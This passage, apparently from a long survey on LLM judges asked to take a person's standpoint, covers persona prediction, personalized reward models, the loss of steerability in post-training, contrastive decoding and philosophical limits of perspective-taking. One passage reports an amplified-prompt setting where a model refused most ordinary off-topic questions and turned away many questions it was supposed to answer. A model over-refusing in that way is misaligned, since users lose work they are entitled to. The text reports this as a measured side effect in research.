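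The paper's remedy was to have the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and to trust only verdicts above a threshold of 80. This can show a user which verdicts to trust, but it doesn't make the judge better at representing anyone. On the full set of survey questions, GPT-4 was right in about 80 per cent of the cases above the threshold and 60 per cent of the rest, but only 480 of 3,015 cases were above it. The method also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 rated its certainty as high almost every time and was no more accurate when it did, while Command R+ gave a high rating only twice in more than 3,000 cases.

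Past decisions should say more about a person's taste than age or religion does. He and colleagues tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, making 100 judgments per task. They then watched replays of their own sessions and explained aloud what they had been thinking. For each annotator, four models received between one and eight of these past judgments as examples, and then predicted the annotator's choices on 60 other pairs. Some prompts also included the spoken reasons, a log of what the annotator had clicked on and for how long, or both. Averaged over the models and the numbers of examples, the percentages of correct predictions were:

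| What the model knew about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Past judgments | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Past judgments and click logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Past judgments and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Past judgments, reasons and click logs | 46.9 | 51.0 |

The annotator's reasons improved the predictions most, perhaps because they can show which quality the annotator put first when the two answers had different strengths, which a bare choice of A does not. Click logs made the predictions worse, presumably because it is hard to infer a priority from ten seconds spent on a paragraph. In the set-up the team recommends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw eight judgments with reasons, and its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 58.1 per cent on harmlessness and from 50.0 to 55.8 per cent on helpfulness.

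Part of the benefit came from using the annotator's own examples. When the team used examples from a different annotator, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the annotators could choose A, B or neutral, and always predicting a person's most frequent label, without reading the answers, was about as accurate as the models were on average. Most of what the models captured may therefore be no more useful than knowing that someone often chooses neutral.

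A general-purpose judge has the most difficulty when a person disagrees with the majority, which happened on 20 per cent of the harmlessness pairs and 23 per cent of the helpfulness pairs. The models predicted the person's exact label on 36.7 per cent of those harmlessness pairs and 36.0 per cent of those helpfulness pairs. He and colleagues point out that predicting the majority's label would score zero on these pairs. Choosing at random among three labels would score 33.3 per cent, so the models did only slightly better than chance. They were also less accurate for annotators who disagreed with the majority more often, for whom an assigned standpoint matters most.

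Training can do more than examples in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared P-GenRM, their personalized reward model, with other methods on two sets of user choices, all built on the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with demographics | not tested | 53.0% |
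| Prompted judge with the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Reward model trained on many users, not personalized | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring and similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

On PRISM, a reward model that had learned what these users tend to like as a group, but had no information about the individual user, beat the prompted judge by seven points, even though the judge was given the user's past choices. P-GenRM improved on that reward model by only two points on PRISM, though it gained more than five on Chatbot Arena. Apparently the prompted judge's main weakness was that its default priorities didn't suit these users in general, and describing each user did little to change that. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since training can also teach a model to notice things it had missed.

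The last row of the table shows P-GenRM, which combines scores for the user with scores for similar users. It first writes 16 different sets of criteria for the user and averages the resulting scores, so that one bad guess about the user matters less. It then scores the same answers from the position of eight users with similar preferences and adds the average of those scores. The similar users' scores can't replace the user's own, and with them alone, accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7 per cent. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered the combined result from 68.1 to 64.6 per cent, perhaps because the extra users were less similar. Adding similar users' scores helps when a user's own record is short, but it also makes the verdicts for an unusual person more like those of the nearest group.

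### Correcting persona ratings with human ones

If the aim is to learn what a group thinks on average, rather than to predict each person's choice, the judge doesn't have to be right. Doubly robust estimation, a statistical method for incomplete data, can combine many cheap ratings from a judge playing a persona with a smaller number of ratings from real members of the group. The estimate of the group's average rating is

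μ̂ = (1/N) Σ [f<sub>i</sub> + (R<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub>)(Y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>)]

N is the number of texts, and f<sub>i</sub> is the persona judge's rating of text i. R<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a person from the group also rated that text and 0 if not. Y<sub>i</sub> is that person's rating, and π<sub>i</sub> is the probability that such a text would get a human rating. For each text, the formula starts with the judge's rating. If a person also rated the text, the formula adds the difference between the person's rating and the judge's, weighted up to account for similar texts that no person rated.

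The weighting matters because people rarely rate a perfectly random sample. Suppose a persona judge rates 500 short and 500 long answers, giving them an average of 3.8 out of 5. People from the group rate 100 of the short answers and 25 of the long ones. Compared with their ratings, the judge's are 0.2 points too high on short answers and 0.8 too high on long ones. A simple average over the 125 answers people rated gives an error of 0.32. But each short answer they rated represents five short answers, and each long one represents 20, so the weighted error is (100 × 5 × 0.2 + 25 × 20 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.5. Subtracting this from 3.8 gives a corrected average of 3.3.

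The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the probabilities π are right or the judge's ratings are right on average for each kind of text. In the first case, the weighted errors measure how far off the judge is on average, however bad its ratings are. In the second, the judge's errors cancel out, so there is nothing to correct even if the probabilities are wrong. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

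An accurate persona judge still helps, because smaller errors vary less and so fewer human ratings are needed for a precise result. A judge that stereotypes, as in the ratings of offensiveness, requires more human ratings. Those ratings also have to cover every kind of text. If no Black rater has seen any long comments, the formula has no data on how the judge misrepresents Black readers of such comments.

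The correction changes the average, not the individual verdicts. Someone could use it to estimate how first-time founders in general rate blunt and gentle advice, provided that some founders supply ratings. They couldn't use it to predict whether the author of a particular business plan would choose Response A.

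## How post-training makes other standpoints harder to adopt

A judge that picks the gentle Response B when it should be judging as the blunt author may have been able to adopt the author's standpoint earlier in its training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) looked for this kind of loss by training models toward one view and testing them at intervals during the training.

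They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when nobody has specified any, from steerability loss, in which explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working as well. A model can show default collapse without steerability loss. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default does little harm if it switches once a user mentions being vegan. Similarly, a narrow default matters less in a judge that can still set it aside when assigned another standpoint, so steerability loss is the greater concern.

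### Training models toward one view

The experiment needed questions on which opposite answers are both reasonable. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *CDEval*, had GPT-4 write 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, then checked them by hand. Each question offers two actions from opposite ends of one of six dimensions on which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures:

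- acceptance of hierarchy or a preference for equal standing
- individualism or collectivism
- avoidance or tolerance of uncertainty
- competition and status or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term orientation
- indulgence or restraint

One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Models already had leanings on such questions in 2023. Wang and colleagues found that the likelihood of favouring the more hierarchical action was 0.24 for GPT-4 and 0.54 for Baichuan2-13B.

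Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, for twelve runs per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also trained Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model trained on preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. All the training used multiple-choice questions. The team kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family, to check whether the effects spread to new topics.

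At each checkpoint, the models answered the test questions with no perspective specified, and then under instructions to follow each of two opposing principles. The instructions told the model to follow the principle without exception, even where it would otherwise prefer something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right action under both principles, based on its probabilities averaged over both orders of the options. A model that always chose the action it was trained to favour would score zero, despite being right half the time.

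### What the models lost

Llama-3.1 could follow both principles on 88 per cent of the test questions before fine-tuning, but on only 0.9 per cent after three passes through the fine-tuning data. When no perspective was specified, it then chose the trained action on almost every question. The results were nearly the same on work and family questions, so the model had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers.

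Most of the loss came very early. Llama's steerability had fallen to 27 per cent after 48 training updates, out of at least 1,314. The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated those answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the view in question:

| Point in training | Steerable multiple-choice questions | Own words: agreement with the trained view, no instruction | Own words: agreement with the opposing view when told to take it |
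|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 updates | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 updates | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

A model that almost never chose the opposing action could thus still argue for the opposing view, though less firmly than before. The training evidently hadn't removed its knowledge of that view. Part of the multiple-choice result may be a habit tied to the format, since the training used the same kind of question. But pairwise judging also requires choosing between supplied answers, so the multiple-choice figures are probably more relevant to judge models.

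These figures are based on the probabilities the models gave to the letters A and B. Some trained models gave almost no probability to either letter, which makes comparing the two less meaningful. In the six Llama runs that still put at least 80 per cent of their probability on the letters, steerability was also 0.9 per cent or less, so the collapse doesn't depend on the letters having low probability. However, the team ran each configuration only once, so it can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

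### How a small preference becomes a fixed default

Reward training can turn a slight preference into a near-certain one. It maximises

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π<sub>base</sub>)

Here π is the model being trained and π<sub>base</sub> is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the starting model. If training could set every probability freely, the best possible result for prompt x would be

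π(y | x) = π<sub>base</sub>(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z

where r is the reward for answer y and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr). When two answers compete, only the difference between their rewards matters, and the odds in favour of the better-rewarded one grow by a factor of exp(β × difference).

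Suppose two views are equally likely at the start and one earns 0.2 more reward, whatever the value of β. With β at 1, the odds in its favour become e<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.22 to 1, so it appears in 55 per cent of answers. With β at 10, the odds are e<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4 to 1, which gives 88 per cent. With β at 30, they are about 403 to 1, which gives 99.8 per cent.

The RLHF runs broadly followed this pattern. Llama chose the trained action by default on 52 per cent of questions at β = 5, 69 per cent at β = 20 and 92 per cent at β = 1,000, though the rise wasn't perfectly smooth.

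Disagreement in the preference data did little to preserve a minority view. When the team reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions, the reward models still ranked the majority's side higher almost every time. At β = 1,000, the default reached 93 per cent, about the same as with unanimous data. With a 55 to 45 split, it still reached 70 per cent.

The formula explains the model's default answers but not why the model becomes less steerable. It applies to each prompt separately, and adding an instruction to take the other view creates a different prompt. If training could adjust the answers to each prompt independently, training on neutral questions would not change the answers to prompts with that instruction. A real model uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt, so the effect can spread, but only an experiment can show whether it does and how far.

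In the DPO runs, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every β tested, but its steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 0.5 and fell below 25 per cent at β = 20. Developers can apparently give a model a firm default with only a modest loss of steerability, provided they don't train it too hard.

Keeping β low didn't reliably preserve steerability in the RLHF runs, though. When Llama answered in its own words, the models trained with weak reward pressure were the least steerable, scoring 4.31 on the seven-point scale at β = 10, compared with 5.38 at β = 1,000. Steerability in these answers depended more on the length of training than on β. The judge also rejected about 30 per cent of the answers at β = 10 as malformed, so this training may have damaged the models more generally.

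### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that ignores an instruction to take another view may be unable to tell which answer fits that view, or it may be able to tell and still not choose it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To tell them apart, they gave the model one of the two principles and asked which action matched it. They told the model that the question wasn't about its own preference and that it should "choose only by how well each response matches the stated principle". They counted a question as recognised if the model chose the right action for both principles.

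This is already a small judging task with an assigned standpoint. In the business plan example, it means asking the judge which response would suit someone who wants bluntness. The failure is a "won't" if the judge names A but still picks B when told to choose as the author, and a "can't" if it names B. In the earlier model of leakage, the fault lay in prioritization. A "can't" failure looks more like a fault of perception, so correcting how the judge weighs considerations wouldn't fix it.

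In most of the failures, the model couldn't follow the instruction. Llama's recognition fell from 76 to 11 per cent during fine-tuning, and on most questions where steering failed, it also failed to recognise the answers. On a smaller set of questions, it recognised both answers correctly but didn't follow the instruction.

However, "can't" may be too strong. Random guessing would get both principles right on roughly a quarter of the questions. Llama did so on only 11 per cent, which suggests that it tended to name the same action whichever principle it was asked about. This could come from a habit of choosing the trained action, even if the model still understood both principles, as its free-text answers suggest it did. Either way, a judge like this gives the wrong answer to a simple question about which response fits the standpoint.

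A model can also be steerable without passing the recognition test. Before fine-tuning, Llama was steerable on 88 per cent of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76 per cent, so on at least 12 per cent it followed both principles without passing the test.

### Training on recognition questions

If lost recognition is what makes a model hard to steer, restoring it should help. The team took the fine-tuned Llama models and trained them further on recognition questions covering both principles, without any instructions to adopt a view. They also repeated the experiment with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, replacing the two principles with the majority opinions of opposing groups. For politics, these were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and for religion, atheists and Protestants. The figures are percentages of test questions:

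| Questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Recognition | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Cultural values | Steerability | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Politics | Recognition | 13 | 33 | 64 |
| Politics | Steerability | 46 | 31 | 66 |
| Religion | Recognition | 14 | 19 | 78 |
| Religion | Steerability | 42 | 32 | 78 |

On cultural values, steerability recovered completely, while the models still chose the trained action by default on an average of 90 per cent of questions. The model trained toward short-term orientation was a clear exception, doing so on only 35 per cent. On politics and religion, the models still chose the trained action by default on about 90 per cent of questions, and they became more steerable than before any of this training. The religion results come from only 50 test questions.

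The recovery took few updates, which also suggests that one-sided training had suppressed the models' knowledge of the opposing view without erasing it.

On the survey questions, one-sided training raised recognition while steerability fell, which complicates the link between the two. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that losing recognition causes steerability to fall. They also note that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so the recovery may partly be practice on a very similar task. However, steerability also recovered when the models answered in their own words, rising from 5.85 to 6.63 on average over both views. These averages exclude malformed answers, which made up 13 per cent of all answers and most of those in one of the twelve runs.

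The similarity of the tasks is a weaker objection for a judge model, because naming the answer that fits a stated view is close to what its users want. It is still unknown whether the benefit would extend from one-line actions and clearly stated principles to cases where the judge compares two long responses and has to infer a person's priorities.

### Evidence from released models

Dierking and colleagues note that one-sided training in a controlled setting differs from how companies train the models they release. Released models learn from data that combines many aims and values. They are usually also trained to follow instructions, which may protect steerability.

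Besides the persona experiments described earlier, there is some evidence of a similar loss in released models. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They define steerability slightly differently, as the ability to adapt to new information in the prompt, which was often a series of one person's earlier answers. Across 76 comparisons, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in 7. But on eight tests of general ability, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the models hadn't simply become worse at learning from examples.

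The post-trained models were also overconfident. Gemma 3's accuracy in predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent after post-training. But its average loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave to that answer fell from about 22 per cent to about 2. A judge like this would be wrong about people only slightly more often, but its confidence would be a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

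These losses don't always occur in judging. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a given person would prefer, which is what a personalised judge does. On choices from Chatbot Arena, post-training raised Gemma's accuracy from 38.0 to 44.6 per cent but lowered Qwen's from 52.0 to 46.3. Sorensen and colleagues note that chat preferences are close to what post-training optimises for, so a judge may do better with ordinary chat users than with people whose standpoints are further from its training.

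They also propose a different kind of post-training, called Spectrum Tuning. It trains the pretrained model to predict varied answers, many of them by individual people, from a description of the task and earlier examples. Because the examples come from many sources with different answers, the model can't predict them well from a single view. On new tasks, the tuned model mostly matched the pretrained model's accuracy and gave more probability to the real answers. On the Chatbot Arena choices, though, it beat ordinary post-training only for Qwen.

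Training a model specifically as a judge can also narrow what it judges well. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that judges fine-tuned on a single evaluation task became classifiers for that task and generalised poorly. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reported that all the judges it tested did somewhat worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. Both results concern new tasks or questions, not new standpoints, but a judge tied so closely to its training data is unlikely to adopt another standpoint easily.

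### Setting the mix of views in advance

Recognition training leaves the collapsed default in place. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the collapse, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target q, which states how often each view should appear when a prompt doesn't specify one. Training then maximises the usual objective minus a further penalty:

(1/η) × KL(p ‖ q)

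Here p is the actual mix of views in the model's answers, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. In theory, the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, training still favors those with higher reward.

In the earlier example, two equally likely views differed in reward by 0.2. If the target is an even split, the odds for the favoured view become

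exp(0.2 × βη / (β + η))

With η at 1 and β at 30, the favoured view now appears in 54.8 per cent of answers instead of 99.8 per cent. The share never rises above 55 per cent, however large β becomes, because βη / (β + η) can't exceed η. Weakening the penalty to η = 10 raises the limit to 88 per cent.

One judge model decides which prompts involve the chosen value, and another rates where each answer falls between the two views. The team tried this in two runs on a version of Llama 3, rewarding one value while setting a target for another. In the first run, the model's default preference for competition over care, the rewarded value, rose from 43 to 97 per cent. Its answers about hierarchy moved closer to their target mix, and their divergence from it fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Progress was slower, partly because many questions involved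 both values and the reward worked against the target.

The method compares the target with the mix of answers across all relevant prompts, so a model could match the target while giving a one-sided answer to every question, as long as the sides balanced out overall. The method also relies on a judge model to rate the answers. If the judge's own values affected its ratings, training would push the model toward the wrong mix even as the measured divergence fell.

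Stance-distribution matching suits judge models less well than recognition training, because someone who asks for a blunt author's verdict doesn't want half the verdicts to favour gentleness. A varied default might help the judge stay able to adopt other standpoints, but the team hasn't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

### Strengthening the instruction

A user who can't retrain a judge may still be able to make its instructions count for more. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this with contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions while the model is writing. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, once with the custom system prompt (the standing instructions that describe the role) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". The method then uses

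z<sub>custom</sub> + α(z<sub>custom</sub> − z<sub>default</sub>)

The difference in brackets is what the custom prompt changed, and α sets how much of that change to add again. With α at 0, the model behaves as usual.

To illustrate how this could work for a judge, suppose (with invented numbers) that under the default prompt the logit for answering "A" is 2.0 lower than the logit for "B". A description of the blunt author narrows the gap by 1.5, to 0.5, so the judge still prefers B and gives A a probability of 38 per cent. With α at 1, the method applies that shift of 1.5 again, which puts A ahead by 1.0 and raises its probability to 73 per cent.

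So the method can help a judge that responds too weakly to its standpoint, but not one that ignores the description entirely, because then there is no effect to amplify. Like telling a judge to commit more fully to its role, the method would probably make a stereotype worse.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on five open models, though not as judges. On a benchmark that measures how far statements about a persona shift a model's answers, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.73 with α at 2. The effect was most striking when the role conflicted with being a capable assistant. When told to play a student who is weak at maths, Qwen2.5-14B still got 91 per cent of the problems right under ordinary prompting, but 31.5 per cent with α at 1 and 11 per cent with α at 2.

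Too much amplification has side effects. With α at 2, the same model's accuracy when playing a strong student fell from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent. In another test, the team told models to answer only questions within a specialism, such as medicine. With α at 2, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81 per cent of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18, but it also accepted only 44 per cent of the questions it was supposed to answer, down from 99. A judge could overcorrect in the same way and choose answers too blunt even for the blunt author.

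The team reduced this problem by replacing the default prompt with one describing the unwanted behaviour, here an assistant that answers everything. Llama then accepted 97 per cent of the proper questions but refused only 55 per cent of the ordinary off-topic ones. If a judge's default verdicts had shown a preference for gentle answers, the prompt could describe a judge with that preference.

Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation. It also needs the model's logits, so people can't use it with a commercial model that only lets them exchange text. The right α varies by task. The team suggests starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt. For a judge, this can be checked by comparing its verdicts with some real choices made by the person whose standpoint it was told to take.

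## Can a judge fully adopt a standpoint it was not trained to hold?

Further training and stronger instructions can bring a judge closer to an assigned standpoint. Whether they could make it adopt that standpoint fully depends partly on what full adoption means.

### Three senses of full adoption

A judge has adopted an author's standpoint, in the weakest sense, if it gives the verdicts the author would give on the pairs it is judging. A stricter definition could also require the judge to reach those verdicts for the author's reasons, or to keep matching the author on new kinds of pairs.

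A judge can reach the same verdicts as an author without using the author's priorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author who likes gentle criticism gives directness a weight of 0.3 and caution 0.7. The judge ignores the instruction to judge as the author and uses its default weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If Response A is one unit more direct and one unit less cautious than Response B, the author's total is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the judge's is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so both pick B. On a hundred such pairs, they would agree every time. But if A is three units more direct and one unit less cautious, the author's total is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and the judge's is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the author picks A and the judge picks B.

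Matching an author's choices on new pairs doesn't prove that a judge shares the author's reasons either. If the author prefers gentle responses and gentle writers use more exclamation marks, the judge might have learned to pick the response with more exclamation marks, which could work for a long time. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) illustrates the general point with a machine that can produce sequences that fit addition without following the rule of addition.

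A judge doesn't need to have the author's feelings to share the author's reasons. A practical test is whether the verdict changes when something the author cares about changes, and stays the same otherwise. If deleting the exclamation marks from B makes the judge switch to A, it wasn't judging for the author's reasons. Asking the judge to explain itself is a weaker test, because judges often leave out what influenced their verdicts.

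### The sceptical argument

The argument that no judge can fully adopt a standpoint goes as follows:

1. Full adoption requires the right verdict in every case.
2. No finite description of a standpoint settles every case.
3. In the unsettled cases, the judge must draw on what training left it.
4. Training favoured some ways of completing those cases over others.

So some of the judge's verdicts depend on its own training and not only on the standpoint.

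In 1982 Saul Kripke drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules to develop a famous defence of the claim that no description settles every case. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 has to add 68 and 57. Their earlier sums fit addition, which gives 125, but they also fit "quus", a function that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing in the record of those sums shows whether they meant plus or quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this argument to language models.

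The same problem arises for the business plan's author, who has chosen blunt criticism ten times. Those choices fit both a general preference for bluntness and a preference for bluntness about everything except fiction. Adding a sentence about fiction to the description would still leave some other subject open. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) gives a similar summary of Wittgenstein's view, that no interpretation of a rule can by itself determine how the rule applies in every possible case.

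In its strongest form, though, Kripke's challenge undermines the rest of the argument, because if nothing about the author determines the right verdict on fiction, the judge can't get it wrong. The sceptic needs only the weaker claim that the author has a preference the description leaves out. That is easy to accept, because nobody can list in advance everything they will care about.

Wittgenstein's own response also makes dependence on training seem less suspicious. He connected following a rule with custom, training and agreement. People who continue a series by adding 2 go on in the same way because they learned to among others who would correct them. On this view, everybody who follows a rule depends on training, and a judge's dependence on it is a problem only if the training didn't prepare the judge to continue as the author would. *Asymmetric Communication* uses the same ideas to deny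 that an isolated system follows rules at all, since only a shared practice makes one continuation correct. A judge whose author regularly overrules its mistakes has at least part of such a practice, and much more of it than a judge that processes thousands of pairs without supervision.

The premises also don't show that full adoption is impossible, because a verdict can depend on the judge's training and still be the one the author would give. The sceptic needs a further premise, that the judge's training sometimes leads it to a different verdict from the author's, and this may be false for a particular author.

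However, a judge can't fully adopt every possible author's standpoint from a description alone. If two people fit the same description but disagree about a pair that it leaves unsettled, a judge that gives one verdict for that description will be wrong about one of them. This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on trained values. A judge with no values would fail in the same way, and so would a human. The limit comes from missing information, so a longer description that distinguishes the two people can reduce it.

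### Cases with no single right verdict

If a standpoint is only a rule, it may not settle every case. For example, if a department lists marking criteria but never says how much each one counts, there may be no correct verdict on some essays. A judge can return no winner for those essays and still be following the criteria fully.

Pan and colleagues' rule names a winner only when every permitted weighting favours the same response. They prove that no rule that avoids unsupported winners can settle more cases. They also prove that if the department later narrows the range of permitted weightings, the rule keeps all its earlier winners and may add new ones. The department can therefore leave some trade-offs open and settle them later without having to reverse any winner the rule has already named.

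Pan and colleagues point out that a person may still prefer one of two responses even when every permitted weighting gives them equal totals. If the person does, a judge that abstains fails to match them. Abstaining also requires the judge to detect that a case is unsettled, and judges often name a winner on such pairs instead.

A person may not make the same choice every time, so a judge told to choose as they would may have no single answer to match. Suppose a person repeatedly shown two closely matched options, A and B, would pick A 80 per cent of the time. A judge that always picks A matches 80 per cent of those choices, and no judge can do better without knowing what makes the person's choices vary. If the choices are independent, any two of them agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, so the judge matches the person more often than the person's own choices match each other.

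For a pair like this, a probability expresses the right answer better than a single winner does. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.8 represents the author more faithfully than one that is certain of A, even though both pick A.

Some researchers already measure judges against a ceiling below perfect agreement. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 in place of human annotators to judge improvements to user interfaces. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 between the judge and the human majority, and averaged 0.724 between individual experts. The study treats 0.724 as the ceiling, which puts GPT-5.4 at 67 per cent of human agreement. GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.591, or 82 per cent.

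That ceiling comes from disagreement between experts, each of whom might be perfectly consistent. It is a reasonable limit for a judge that represents experts in general, but a judge assigned to one expert could in principle exceed it. The ceiling also did not explain all of the judge's errors. GPT-5.4 gave positive verdicts too readily, and adding one sentence encouraging caution raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48.

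### Knowledge of other people's values

The phrase "what training left it" covers both a model's own priorities and its knowledge of other people's. A language model's training data includes harsh reviews and kind ones, along with arguments about which are more useful. If the model is told to judge as a blunt founder, it may decide an unsettled case using what such founders have written. The verdict then depends on training, as the sceptical argument claims, but not on the trained assistant's own values.

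Dierking and colleagues give this objection some support, since the models they trained toward one view could still argue for the opposite one. But a model can know what blunt founders have written without knowing what they want. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models can misinterpret people's behaviour and copy choices that don't indicate a relevant preference. One of its experiments gave models people's subjective preferences between currencies, which were inconsistent with the currencies' values. Similarly, a judge might see that founders often hire cheap consultants and conclude that they like cheap advice, when they had no money.

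A judge with accurate knowledge of founders in general can still be wrong about this one, and its verdict would then be a mistake about the author, or a stereotype, rather than leakage. To tell these causes apart, a researcher could use pairs where the description doesn't settle the choice and the judge's default verdict differs from what most blunt founders choose. If the judge sides with the founders, it is probably using its knowledge of them, whereas keeping to its default would more likely reflect its own priorities.

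The sceptic's claim that training favours some completions over others is better supported. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge model gave consistent verdicts 86 per cent of the time when the same comparison was repeated with ordinary random variation in its output, while different judges agreed with each other only 76 per cent of the time. So the choice of model affects verdicts beyond the random variation within each model. However, the judges were not assigned a standpoint, and the differences could come from what the models perceive as well as from their values.

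### How people take another's standpoint

People also have trouble setting their own view aside. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that people estimate someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting step by step until the estimate seems plausible. Because they stop at the first plausible estimate, they usually end up too close to their own view.

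In one experiment, students heard an ambiguous phone message recommending a comedian. Some had read that the caller loved the show, and others that he hated it, which made the message sound sarcastic. Students who rated what the caller meant, on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), differed by 1.13 points depending on which story they had read. Other students predicted how a listener who knew neither story would take the message. That listener would hear the same recording either way, so the predictions should not have differed, but they differed by 0.61 points. The students had therefore adjusted for the listener's lack of knowledge a little less than half as far as they should have.

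Time and effort reduced the bias. Students who had three seconds to answer predicted "sarcastic" 66 per cent of the time after the negative story and 28 per cent after the positive one. Students told to take their time predicted it 50 and 45 per cent of the time, a gap that was not statistically significant. In a taste test, students who knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi estimated that 64.8 per cent of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. A chance to win a $50 voucher for the best estimate lowered this to 54.4 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that uninformed tasters had achieved.

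These results count against the idea that nobody can set aside their own view, although a bias too small to detect in a sample of students could still affect individual cases. The experiments also concern what other people know or perceive more than what they value. *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) comes closer to values. Owners tend to value a possession more because it is theirs, and people who don't own it fail to appreciate this when they deal with owners. The paper describes how difficult this is to learn.

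Epley and colleagues' last experiment seems to count against the simple model of leakage used earlier, in which the judge mixes the standpoint's weights with its own. Some students estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous email as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. After a negative story, the average estimate was 60.8 per cent and the range ran from 59.3 to 73.2. After a positive story, the estimate was 78.1 and the range ran from 64.1 to 78.3. Both estimates were near the end of the range closest to the students' own view. A weighted mixture should have put them near the middle, so the students seem to have stopped adjusting away from their own view too soon.

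A judge model may not work the same way, particularly if it answers without reasoning first. But researchers could run the same test by asking a judge for a group's plausible range of ratings in one conversation and for a single rating in another. If the single rating falls at the end of that range nearest the judge's default rating, telling the judge to keep adjusting might help more than telling it to give the group's values more weight.

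The philosopher Alvin Goldman explains egocentric errors differently. In his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, he defends simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position and using their own minds to work out what they would think or do. In his account, the simulation goes wrong when people fail to "quarantine" their own beliefs and desires, which then enter it as if they were the other person's. This closely resembles leakage in a judge told to answer as someone else.

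Saxe (2005) argues in *Against Simulation* that people don't mainly understand others by simulating them. If they did, they should reproduce the other person's biases, but they often fail to predict them. She concludes that people rely on a theory of how minds work, which can be mistaken. A judge could fail in either way. Its own priorities might influence how it plays the author, or it might predict the author's views from a false generalization about founders. Better separation from its own priorities would fix only the first problem.

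*Under Influence* (2016) argues that simulation also has the opposite effect, leading people to mistake someone else's beliefs for their own. Judges showed something similar when they shifted blame away from an editor called "Me", moving toward a standpoint nobody had assigned. If a judge has to represent several people, starting a new conversation for each one is an easy precaution.

### Predicting a Supreme Court justice

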